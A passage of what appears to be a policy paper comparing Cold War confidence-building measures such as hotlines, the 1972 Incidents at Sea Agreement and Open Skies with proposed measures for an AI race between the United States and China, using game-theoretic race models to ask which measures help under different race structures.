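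War tested both pledges within four months. Soviet leaders learned a few days ahead that Egypt and Syria would attack Israel on 6 October. They began to fly Soviet families out of the region but did not consult Washington. The United States also put its forces on alert on 24 October without consulting Moscow. Between the attack and the alert, Kissinger flew to Moscow and negotiated ceasefire terms with Brezhnev. That looks like the promised consultation, though the two would probably have met without a pledge.

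Soviet support for one side in Angola's civil war in 1975 and the later invasion of Afghanistan convinced many Americans that the Basic Principles were worthless. Soviet leaders valued the document mainly as recognition that the Soviet Union was America's equal, and saw no conflict between it and helping friendly movements abroad. Neither government formally renounced either pledge, so both would look durable in a list of agreements still in force.

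The naval agreement fared better in the same war. It banned specific acts, such as aiming guns at another ship, and a captain knows whether he has done that. The governments had no such clear test for whether an airlift of weapons to Egypt counted as seeking unilateral advantage, so each could accuse the other of breaking its pledges and excuse its own conduct. The pledges also covered the whole rivalry, and keeping them would have meant giving up gains that both governments wanted.

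### How much a measure exposes

The Open Skies Treaty was extremely precise, yet its two main members left it, so clear wording can't fully explain why some measures lasted. Open Skies let a rival photograph almost any site in a member's country, while a launch notice reveals little more than a date and two areas on a map.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why that difference might matter. Two states rarely agree to stop arming, even though both would save a great deal of money and each could prove it had stopped by allowing inspections. The difficulty is that an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state much easier to defeat, and often no arrangement does both.

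In their model, an agreement can work without inspections if:

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\;\ge\;\delta\lambda G-k$$

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Arming secretly costs a state *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*, and success would leave the state better off by *G* than being caught and punished by its rival. The left side is what the state could lose by cheating. *S* is the value the agreement saves by preventing an arms race or a war. The cheat loses it if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the arming fails and the rival detects the attempt, which has probability *τ*. The factor *δ* discounts the future. If *τ* is too low, the rival needs inspectors, and the inspected state has to consider what else those inspectors will see.

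Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily see under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 missile treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

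Confidence-building measures don't limit weapons, so the model doesn't describe them directly, but similar reasoning applies. Satellites detect almost every long-range launch, so *τ* is close to 1 for a government that fails to announce a test. The government would also gain almost nothing by keeping quiet, so *G* is close to zero. Launch notices therefore need no inspectors. Under Open Skies, by contrast, the purpose of the agreement was to expose the host country to observation, and the host received only the right to observe the other countries in return.

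The theory is less helpful in explaining who leaves and when. The United States probably had less to fear from the flights than Russia did, because it was the more open country and had excellent satellites, but it left first. The US–China telephone lines expose nothing that a caller wants to hide, but Beijing has refused to answer in several crises.

### Other explanations of survival

The surviving measures are also cheap. A hotline needs some equipment and a few operators, while Open Skies needed special aircraft, trained crews and access to a rival's airfields. But low cost hasn't protected the lines between North and South Korea. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2024) cites them as evidence of the value of hotlines, yet North Korea has stopped answering several times, including in April 2023, because ignoring a call is an easy way to show anger.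 Some demanding measures have also lasted. Foreign officers were still visiting Russian bases in 2019, more than thirty years after the first Stockholm inspections and five years after Russia seized Crimea.

Winkler argues that the naval agreement lasted because officers ran it and kept it away from politics. Duty officers also handle the launch notices. But officers flew together under Open Skies too, until their governments ended the flights, and officers ran the US–China maritime talks that Beijing suspended in 2022. Management by officers seems to help only as long as political leaders choose not to interfere.

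Exit terms also affect how long an agreement lasts. New START had an end date and lapsed when the two governments did not agree on a replacement. The naval agreement renews automatically, which protects it from neglect but not from a government that has decided to leave. Open Skies had no end date and the same six-month notice period, and the United States and Russia both left it.

Pedrozo's explanation is that both sides benefited equally. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the world's oceans, whereas American and Chinese views of the law of the sea are irreconcilable. That may be why Beijing finds it easier to suspend its maritime talks with Washington. But the talks have resumed after each suspension, even though the two sides' patrols remain unequal.

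A government can give up a measure more easily if it has a substitute. Satellites provided much of the same information as Open Skies flights, at least for Washington. But satellites can't provide advance notice of a missile test, so launch notifications have no comparable substitute. The hotline is the main exception, because leaders have kept it even though they have had other ways to reach each other since at least 1973 and often prefer them. The availability of substitutes may therefore be a better predictor of whether governments use a measure than of whether they keep it.

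The best explanation for which measures lasted seems to be who gets hurt when one side stops. A state that withholds a launch notice endangers itself, while one that refuses an observation flight mainly deprives its rival of information. But there are exceptions. American and Russian crews still meet at sea and both could get hurt, yet their navies seem to have held no review for five years. Russia also stopped sending data on its forces, even though alarming its neighbours could eventually harm it.

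The table can't show which explanation is right, because it has only twelve rows and six yes-or-no traits can combine in 64 ways. Many of the traits also occur together. For example, a measure that exposes little usually costs little and is easy to leave to officers.

### Are the survivors merely shallow?

If the surviving measures are cheap and expose little, perhaps they survived because they never mattered. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give the general form of this objection. Applied to confidence-building measures, it goes as follows:

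1. Governments choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to keep breaking.
2. They are often unwilling to punish violations, so they prefer agreements that need little enforcement.
3. The agreements that need least enforcement are shallow ones, which ask for little.
4. Breaking a shallow agreement gains a government almost nothing, so governments keep it even when relations are bad.
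5. A measure's long life may therefore show only that it was shallow. It doesn't show that the measure reduced danger, or that a more demanding one would last.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

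Their model of a tariff treaty shows why enforcement limits what governments can agree on. Both sides start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation for cheating can hold them to a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't hold them to more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The arms agreements of the 1970s look similarly shallow. SALT II would have reduced launchers and bombers but let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%.

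The history of arms control since 1996 has strengthened the objection. At the time, the main exceptions seemed to be the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, reduced armies in Europe and cut strategic arsenals, none of which provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suspected that these treaties were less deep than they looked, because the Soviet Union that might have kept the weapons no longer existed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the missile treaty, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and Open Skies as abandoned. New START has since expired, but the launch notices continue.

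This is a good reason not to expect a demanding agreement to last just because an undemanding one did. It is a weaker reason to dismiss undemanding agreements, since a small change in behaviour can prevent a large harm. Arthur Stein's *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) distinguishes problems in which each side is tempted to exploit the other from problems in which both want to avoid the same outcome and only need to agree how. Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) adds that in the second case, governments may disagree about which rule to adopt, but once they have adopted one, neither gains by breaking it alone.

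Suppose two ships are approaching each other head-on. If each captain picks a side at random, they turn into each other's path half the time. A rule that both turn to starboard prevents this. The captains give up nothing by following it, because they had to turn one way or the other. No court has to enforce it, because a captain who breaks it is likely to hit the other ship.

Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as the share of the possible joint benefits that it captures. Because that share is hard to estimate, they instead measure how far the agreement makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. The starboard rule is very deep by the definition but shallow by the measure. Downs and colleagues accept that a small amount of regulation may bring large benefits, and their argument about enforcement concerns agreements that states are tempted to break.

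Launch notices are close to the starboard rule, since neither government wants the other to mistake a test for an attack. The naval agreement is mixed. Both navies want to avoid accidental collisions, so each has its own reasons to follow the rules on signals. But the navies had used harassment for a purpose in the 1960s, so the bans on it were not shallow. The fact that those bans mostly held in the 1980s is therefore more impressive than the survival of launch notices. The close passes of 2016 and 2017 put the bans under more strain.

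The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, gives another reason not to treat an agreement's survival as evidence that it works. It argues that Washington overlooks violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This doesn't fit recent American policy very well, because Washington left the missile treaty and Open Skies, citing Russian violations both times. But it is a fair warning about agreements that remain in force while little happens under them. The Vienna Document is now in that position with Russia, and the naval agreement may be moving towards it.

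### What the evidence says about effects

Researchers disagree about what the measures achieved. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, credits them with an essential role in improving East–West relations. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, call modest two-country agreements on launch notices "durable and successful". *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little indication that the European rules gave either side confidence in the other's good intentions, and notes that exercises remained a source of conflict.

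Part of the disagreement over whether confidence-building measures worked comes from their name. A launch notice can prevent a misreading even if the officer who receives it has no confidence in the government that sent it. But the fact that a notification system lasted isn't enough to show that it worked.

The best evidence comes from single episodes, such as Johnson's message about the *Saratoga*'s aircraft in 1967 and the Soviet harassment that stopped after an American complaint in 1983. Neither episode shows what would have happened without the message or complaint. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* calls such lines "important, if imperfect", and these cases probably can't support a stronger claim.

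Comparing the number of incidents before and after an agreement is unreliable, partly because governments tend to seek rules after an unusually bad period. The United States proposed naval talks in March 1968, ten months after the *Walker* collisions, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber that had been making close passes over the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Some improvement was likely after such a bad period, even without an agreement.

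Changes in naval activity also make it harder to tell whether an agreement worked. If, hypothetically, incidents fell by half after an agreement but the two navies also met 40% less often, incidents per meeting would have fallen by only about 17% (0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.83).

The table leaves out proposals that officials dropped early, so its survival rate overstates the chance that a randomly chosen proposal would have lasted.

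Agreements to limit conventional forces are related to confidence-building measures but usually more demanding. In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) counts 37 of them since 1919 and classifies each period by its political mood. Governments signed 29 in optimistic periods, which make up only about a third of the years, so they signed roughly seven times as many a year as in gloomy periods. Many were peace settlements after the world wars, but the gap is similar from 1948 onwards, with eight agreements in about fifteen optimistic years and five in about sixty gloomy ones.

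Mood seems to matter less once an agreement exists. Lippert also lists the status of 29 agreements, after combining some of the original 37. Ten remain in force: three of the seven from gloomy periods and seven of the other 22. The numbers are too small to show that agreements made in gloomy periods last longer, but there is no sign that they are especially fragile. Anyone who judges a period's mood afterwards also knows how the period ended, which weakens the classification.

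Domestic politics may also affect both whether states sign an agreement and how their relations develop afterwards. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book in which Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise before the Stockholm agreement is an example. If a new leader both signs an agreement and pursues a friendlier policy, comparing relations before and after the agreement will attribute the policy's effects to the agreement.

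The largest dataset doesn't solve these problems. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, records 303 measures among 125 pairs of rival states from 1945 to 2006, with 5,959 observations, one for each pair in each year. Its broad definition covers 187 two-country treaties, 61 treaties among several countries and 55 international organisations, including NATO. It scores each measure from 1 to 5 for expected effectiveness, on the theory that a signal is more convincing when it requires a greater sacrifice from the sender. A single exchange of information scores 1, regular exchanges score 3 and verified limits score 4. The Incidents at Sea Agreement scores 3.

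These scores come from the texts of the agreements and record what theory predicts, so they can't also be evidence that the measures worked. The dataset is no better for studying durability, because Bernauer and colleagues left out most exit dates, assuming that leaving was rare. With Russia since 2006, exercise observation and the treaty on conventional forces, both at level 4, have fared worse than the naval agreement at level 3. This suggests a drawback of costly signals, that the measures that reveal most about a government's intentions may be the first that a hostile government stops.

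Hotlines seem to have had even less systematic study. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, lists more rigorous research on their effectiveness as one project donors could fund.

The naval agreements might allow a better test, because twelve NATO members signed them with Moscow at different times. If the rules worked, dangerous encounters should have become rarer for Britain after 1986 and for West Germany after 1988, compared with allies that had not yet signed. This comparison would control for changes in Soviet behaviour that affected all the allies equally. It would need records of how often each ally's ships and aircraft met Soviet ones, which navies may not want to release.

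Marie-France Desjardins raised a different doubt in 1996, about whether the measures are worth the trouble. *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* argues that supporters had oversold them, underestimated the obstacles to meaningful agreements and mostly ignored the political and military consequences. In Desjardins's view, the measures take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing a rivalry and can fail just as easily. They may also distract governments from the dispute itself or become a precondition for discussing it.

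Some of the record supports this. Open Skies was slow to enter into force and the joint warning centre never opened, but the naval agreement needed only two short rounds of talks. There is also little sign that the smaller measures crowded out larger ones, since the same summit produced both the rules for ships and the first limits on strategic weapons.

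## How the measures perform in different kinds of AI race

Most of the measures that lasted helped Washington and Moscow avoid an outcome that neither wanted, while the ones that collapsed mainly let each side observe the other. This difference may matter for AI, because a measure that helps in one kind of race can be useless or harmful in another, and nobody knows which kind the competitors are in. Some analysts think each side will race whatever its rival does, while others think each would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same.

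### Four race structures

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to compare the possibilities. Two players each decide whether to be careful, accepting delay for the sake of testing and safeguards, or to race. The illustrative payoffs below show what one player gets, and the other player faces the same numbers.

| Race structure | Both careful | Careful alone | Racing alone | Both racing |
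|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side always scores one point more by racing, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this game to set out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. It traces that case to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts have reportedly influenced policy in Washington, and to the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls it imperative to win. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium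 the two countries sabotage each other. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is named after the same game.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each player does best when both are careful, but a player who is careful alone earns nothing, so distrust can lead both to race. Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in this game. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was inclined to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks to model two rival firms.

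In Chicken, two drivers steer towards each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. A player therefore wants to race if the rival is careful and to be careful if the rival races. The game describes the position of someone who thinks an all-out race would end in catastrophe but hopes the other side will slow down first. Few people argue for that position openly, perhaps because it is awkward to admit, but competitors can end up in it without intending to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that take time to notice that a rival has stopped each prefer to stop second.

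In deadlock, each side would rather have both race than have both be careful. The investor Marc Andreessen seems close to this view, since he has written that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance. In a comment on the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that deadlock appears when the players think catastrophe is very unlikely and winning would help them more than losing would hurt them. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes the related argument that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

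These views differ mainly on how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how changes in those beliefs move two states from one kind of game to another. The paper assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so whether pausing is better depends on how harmful the catastrophe would be. If the harm is low and the states are nearly level, both race. If the harm is higher, the states may reach something like a stag hunt, or a lopsided game in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Pausing also becomes more attractive if the winner gains less or if there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

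When the cost is very high, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. The table leaves out this fifth structure because neither side needs persuading.

Small changes in belief can change which game the rivals are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would let the winner dominate everyone else, so they lower the payoff from racing alone to equal the payoff when both sides are careful. Racing is then no longer always the best choice, because a state gains nothing by racing against a careful rival. Washington and Beijing may also hold different beliefs and so be playing different games. One competition can also contain several games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken.

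### When inspectors bring good news

Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.4 chance that its rival is being careful. It sends inspectors to the rival's laboratories and data centres, they report good news, and the estimate rises to 0.8. If *q* is the estimate and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four payoffs in the order of the table, the expected payoffs are:

$$\text{care: } qa+(1-q)b \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } qc+(1-q)d$$

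In the stag hunt, before the inspection, care is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6 and racing 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, so the government races. Afterwards care is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 and racing 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so it switches to care. The same sums for all four games give:

| Race structure | Care, *q* = 0.4 | Racing, *q* = 0.4 | Care, *q* = 0.8 | Racing, *q* = 0.8 | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
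| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | Stays racing |
| Stag hunt | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | Racing to care |
| Chicken | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | Care to racing |
| Deadlock | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | Stays racing |

In a game of chicken, learning that the rival is careful gives a government a reason to race, because a careful rival will probably back down. If both governments are careful, inspect each other and draw this conclusion, both race and each government's payoff falls from 3 to 0.

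The result also depends on how convincing the inspection is. The best reply changes when the estimate *q* reaches 2/3 in the stag hunt and 1/2 in chicken. An inspection that raised *q* only to 0.6 would leave a stag-hunt player racing (2.4 for care against 2.6) but would still tip a chicken player into racing (2.2 against 2.4). With these payoffs, such an inspection would do harm in chicken without helping in the other games.

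Whether a government benefits from admitting inspectors depends on the game and on whether it is racing. In the stag hunt, a careful host gains from inspection, because its payoff rises from 0 to 4 once the visitor is reassured. In chicken, inspection lowers a careful host's payoff from 3 to 1, so it would rather keep its rival uncertain. A host that is racing in chicken would rather be inspected, because a rival that sees it racing will probably give way. So a government that refuses inspectors isn't necessarily hiding that it is racing.

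These games are played once, which makes observation look less useful in the prisoner's dilemma than it is. Suppose the players meet every year, value each year's payoff at 80% of the previous year's, and stop being careful for good once they catch the other racing. A cheat earns 4 a year until the rival notices and 1 a year after that, compared with 3 a year for staying careful. If cheating comes to light after *L* years, restraint pays as long as:

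$$3\;\ge\;4\,(1-0.8^{L})+0.8^{L}$$

This holds if detection takes up to four years, but not if it takes five. Observation can therefore sustain care in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by letting players punish carelessness quickly. It doesn't do this in deadlock, because the players prefer the supposed punishment to mutual care.

### Race models with better and worse information

Inspectors may also learn how capable a rival is, as distinct from how careful it is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how this knowledge affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. If there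 is no disaster, the AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

With two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters more, full enmity (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less, half the enmity (*μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

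Ignorance is safest here because a team that knows nothing about its position can't tell whether a gamble is worthwhile. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. Which of these situations is more common depends on the numbers, so openness raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second. Armstrong and colleagues call the general pattern a curse of too much information and treat cases like the second row as exceptions.

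Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that the exception covers more ground. They keep most of the assumptions, limit the race to two states and drop the one that the higher score always wins. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state *i* beats state *j* with probability:

$$\Pr(i\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_i-k_j)}}$$

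Here *e* is the mathematical constant, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 6. Races generally become more dangerous as *m* rises, because cutting corners increases the chance of winning by more. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in very decisive races, above about *m* = 6 in the plotted case. Below that, states more often learn that they are far apart, so they compete less. Races remain safest, or tied for safest, when neither state knows even its own capability.

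Much of the dispute about openness is therefore about how high *m* is. People who expect AGI to bring a decisive military advantage are assuming a high *m*, and in such a race publishing capabilities could be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it, which would make a small lead less reliable and openness safer.

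Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the missile and space races of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States built up its own force quickly. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. Eisenhower had been in no hurry to launch a satellite, but the public Soviet success made a delayed American project urgent. The cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen to illustrate it.

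In both models each side makes a single choice, so neither can react when the other slows down. Two models from 2026 let them react. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is long, the race can continue forever, because a firm that stops first may lose too much ground before the other responds. If detection is fast and the firms are rational, the race ends soon after they would have stopped under perfect observation.

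Faster detection can also do harm when firms doubt each other's willingness to stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that some firms would never stop. In one of their numerical examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is one that might. The two can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other has stopped, so both wait and the race goes on until disaster. Below about 0.6, stopping becomes possible again because a firm that goes first can expect a quick response. A gradual improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse before it makes them better.

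*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up or slow down as they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. At low risk, both firms race. At high risk, they can hold their technology to the pace of safety research even if each hides its newest models for a long time. At intermediate risk, this restraint works only if firms reveal new models soon enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival reacts. The model is about profit-seeking firms, though the paper suggests it might also apply to the United States and China. If it does, transparency between them matters most at intermediate risk.

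People don't always respond to a race as these calculations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind. Unsafe choices raised the risk only to the player who made them, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind helped drive unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk alone could not explain them. An AI disaster, by contrast, could hurt both sides, and volunteers may not behave as governments would. Still, the results are a reason to worry about inspections that mainly show a government how far ahead its rival is.

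### Halving the chance of a misreading

A hotline or a conduct rule works differently, by making each side less likely to misread an incident as an attack. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that each year has a 0.1 chance of a serious incident, such as a data-centre fire that looks like sabotage or an autonomous drone that strays across a border. The other side misreads an incident as an attack with probability 0.2, and each misreading causes a loss of 100 to each side. The expected yearly loss to each side is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.0. A rule or hotline that halves the chance of misreading, and costs 0.2 a year to run, reduces the loss to 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 = 1.2.

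The gain of 0.8 is the same in all four structures. The expected loss lowers every payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't change whether care or racing is the better reply. In the stag hunt, for example, the payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2 become 2, −2, 1 and 0 without the measure and 2.8, −1.2, 1.8 and 0.8 with it. A government can therefore adopt the measure without knowing which race it is in or whether its rival is careful. On these assumptions the measure, unlike inspection, is structure-robust, meaning it performs acceptably in every plausible race structure.

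The most doubtful assumption is that incidents stay equally common. If governments feel safer, they may send more patrols, run more aggressive cyber operations or give autonomous weapons more freedom. With a yearly incident probability of *p*, the loss with the measure is 10*p* + 0.2, which reaches the original 2.0 when *p* is 0.18. Above that, the false sense of safety adds more loss than the measure prevents. A measure that reduced misreading by only a quarter would offset a smaller rise in incidents. The loss would be 1.7 if incidents stayed equally common, and would exceed 2.0 if *p* rose above 0.12. Nobody has measured how much the Cold War hotline reduced misreading, so it is hard to know which case is more realistic.

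The claim about all four structures also depends on incidents being equally likely whether or not the players race. If racing makes incidents more likely, fear of accidents can help keep competitors careful. Suppose each side that races adds 0.1 to the yearly probability of an incident. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing normally scores one point more than care, but without the measure it now also adds 2.0 to the expected loss, so both sides are careful. A measure that cut misreading by 60% would reduce that added loss to 0.8, and racing would again score higher. If both then raced, each would end up with −1.6, compared with 1.0 when both were careful without the measure.

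*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows the same effect on a larger scale. With one set of parameters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold development to the pace of safety research only if the model's measure of danger is at least 0.5. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.4 would leave racing as the only outcome of the kind they study. But that danger comes from the technology itself, and a hotline between armed forces would barely reduce it. The concern applies more to anything that makes racing itself look safer. Faster progress in safety research favours restraint in their model, so it doesn't have this drawback.

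### Governments that want the risk to stay

So far both sides have wanted fewer accidents. The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, explained why a government might not. A leader can hardly make a credible threat to start a nuclear war on purpose, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a leader can credibly do something that might start one by accident, and leave the other side to end the danger by giving way. This tactic, called brinkmanship, depends on a risk that neither side fully controls. The unexplained American alert of October 1973 and the low Russian passes over American destroyers in 2016 and 2017 seem to have worked partly in this way.

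For a government like this, the threat of an incident may be worth an expected loss of 2.0. Suppose it is racing in a game of chicken, and fear of an incident makes its rival 20 percentage points more likely to be careful. That raises the government's payoff by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, exactly what it would gain from the rule. If the fear has any larger effect, the government would rather keep the risk.

Brinkmanship gives a government more reason to reject conduct rules than to reject hotlines. A ban on mock attacks removes one way to frighten the other side, while a hotline can help a government explain what it wants in return for backing down. In 1967, Kosygin used the Washington–Moscow line to threaten as well as to reassure.

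It is less clear that anyone could use the danger of AI itself in this way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. Between nuclear powers, waiting keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more a state must stand to gain from a first strike before it would launch one. In the paper's model of the AGI race, one side's waiting doesn't make catastrophe less likely, so the expected damage doesn't affect the decision to go ahead, and frightening the rival would not slow it down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches the opposite conclusion, because in its analysis a state that pauses does reduce the danger.

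A government that wants a conflict is a harder case because it no longer faces the loss of 100. If it would gain 50 from a clash, the original risk is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1.0 a year to it, and the measure reduces this to 0.3 after running costs. It might refuse the measure, but signing it and using the channel to deceive would serve it better. Russia's assurances about its February 2022 exercise in Belarus show that advance notice can do little when a government wants a conflict.

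AI could give this motive even to a government with no wish to conquer anyone. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to fight before that happens. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that tries to avoid such a war by signalling that it would not use powerful AI against its rival's sovereignty. It could make that promise over a hotline, but a leading state with aggressive plans would make the same promise, so the promise alone should not reassure the rival. To be credible, the leading state would have to do something that a state planning to dominate its rival would lose too much by imitating.

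An outsider may also want a clash, such as a terrorist group that stages a cyberattack and makes it look like the work of a rival power. Both governments would then want to find out quickly who did it, and a hotline that each trusts the other to answer would be more useful than in an ordinary accident.

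## AI versions of the measures and the limits of the comparison

Researchers have proposed AI versions of all four kinds of Cold War measure, but rival governments have agreed on very little so far. The United States and China have twice affirmed that humans should stay in charge of certain military decisions, and they have promised a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The promised channel resembles the Cold War measures that lasted, but it may be harder to use because an AI incident can start inside a company, produce nothing that radar can detect, and surprise the people who built the system.

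| Kind | Cold War model | AI version | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct rule | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Rules for encounters with uncrewed and autonomous craft | Proposed |
| Communication | Hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel | Agreed in principle, with no public procedures |
| Advance notification | Launch notices, 1988 | Notice of large training runs, risky tests or military deployments | Proposed |
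| Observation | Exercise observers, Open Skies | Shared test results, inspection of data centres | Washington expects to exchange testing methods; inspection is only proposed |

### Uncrewed craft and the rules of 1972

"AI and International Stability", a 2021 CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. The report also suggests marking autonomous craft and keeping them out of agreed areas.

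The 1972 agreement leaves a gap partly because it defines an aircraft as a manned craft and a warship as a ship with a crew under naval discipline. Its duties of care therefore do not clearly protect a drone.

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance drone, over the Black Sea. According to the Pentagon, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it until one hit its propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost height after a sharp turn. It also complained that the drone had flown with its transponder off towards an area that Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

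If the Reaper had carried a crew, the American navy could have called the passes a plain breach of the 1972 rules. That might not have stopped the passes, since Russian pilots had flown almost as dangerously around crewed aircraft in 2017. The absence of a crew also affects how governments respond. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Because no crew is at risk, harassing a drone is less risky for the harasser and less likely to start a war. Governments may therefore not want to give drones quite the same protection as crewed aircraft.

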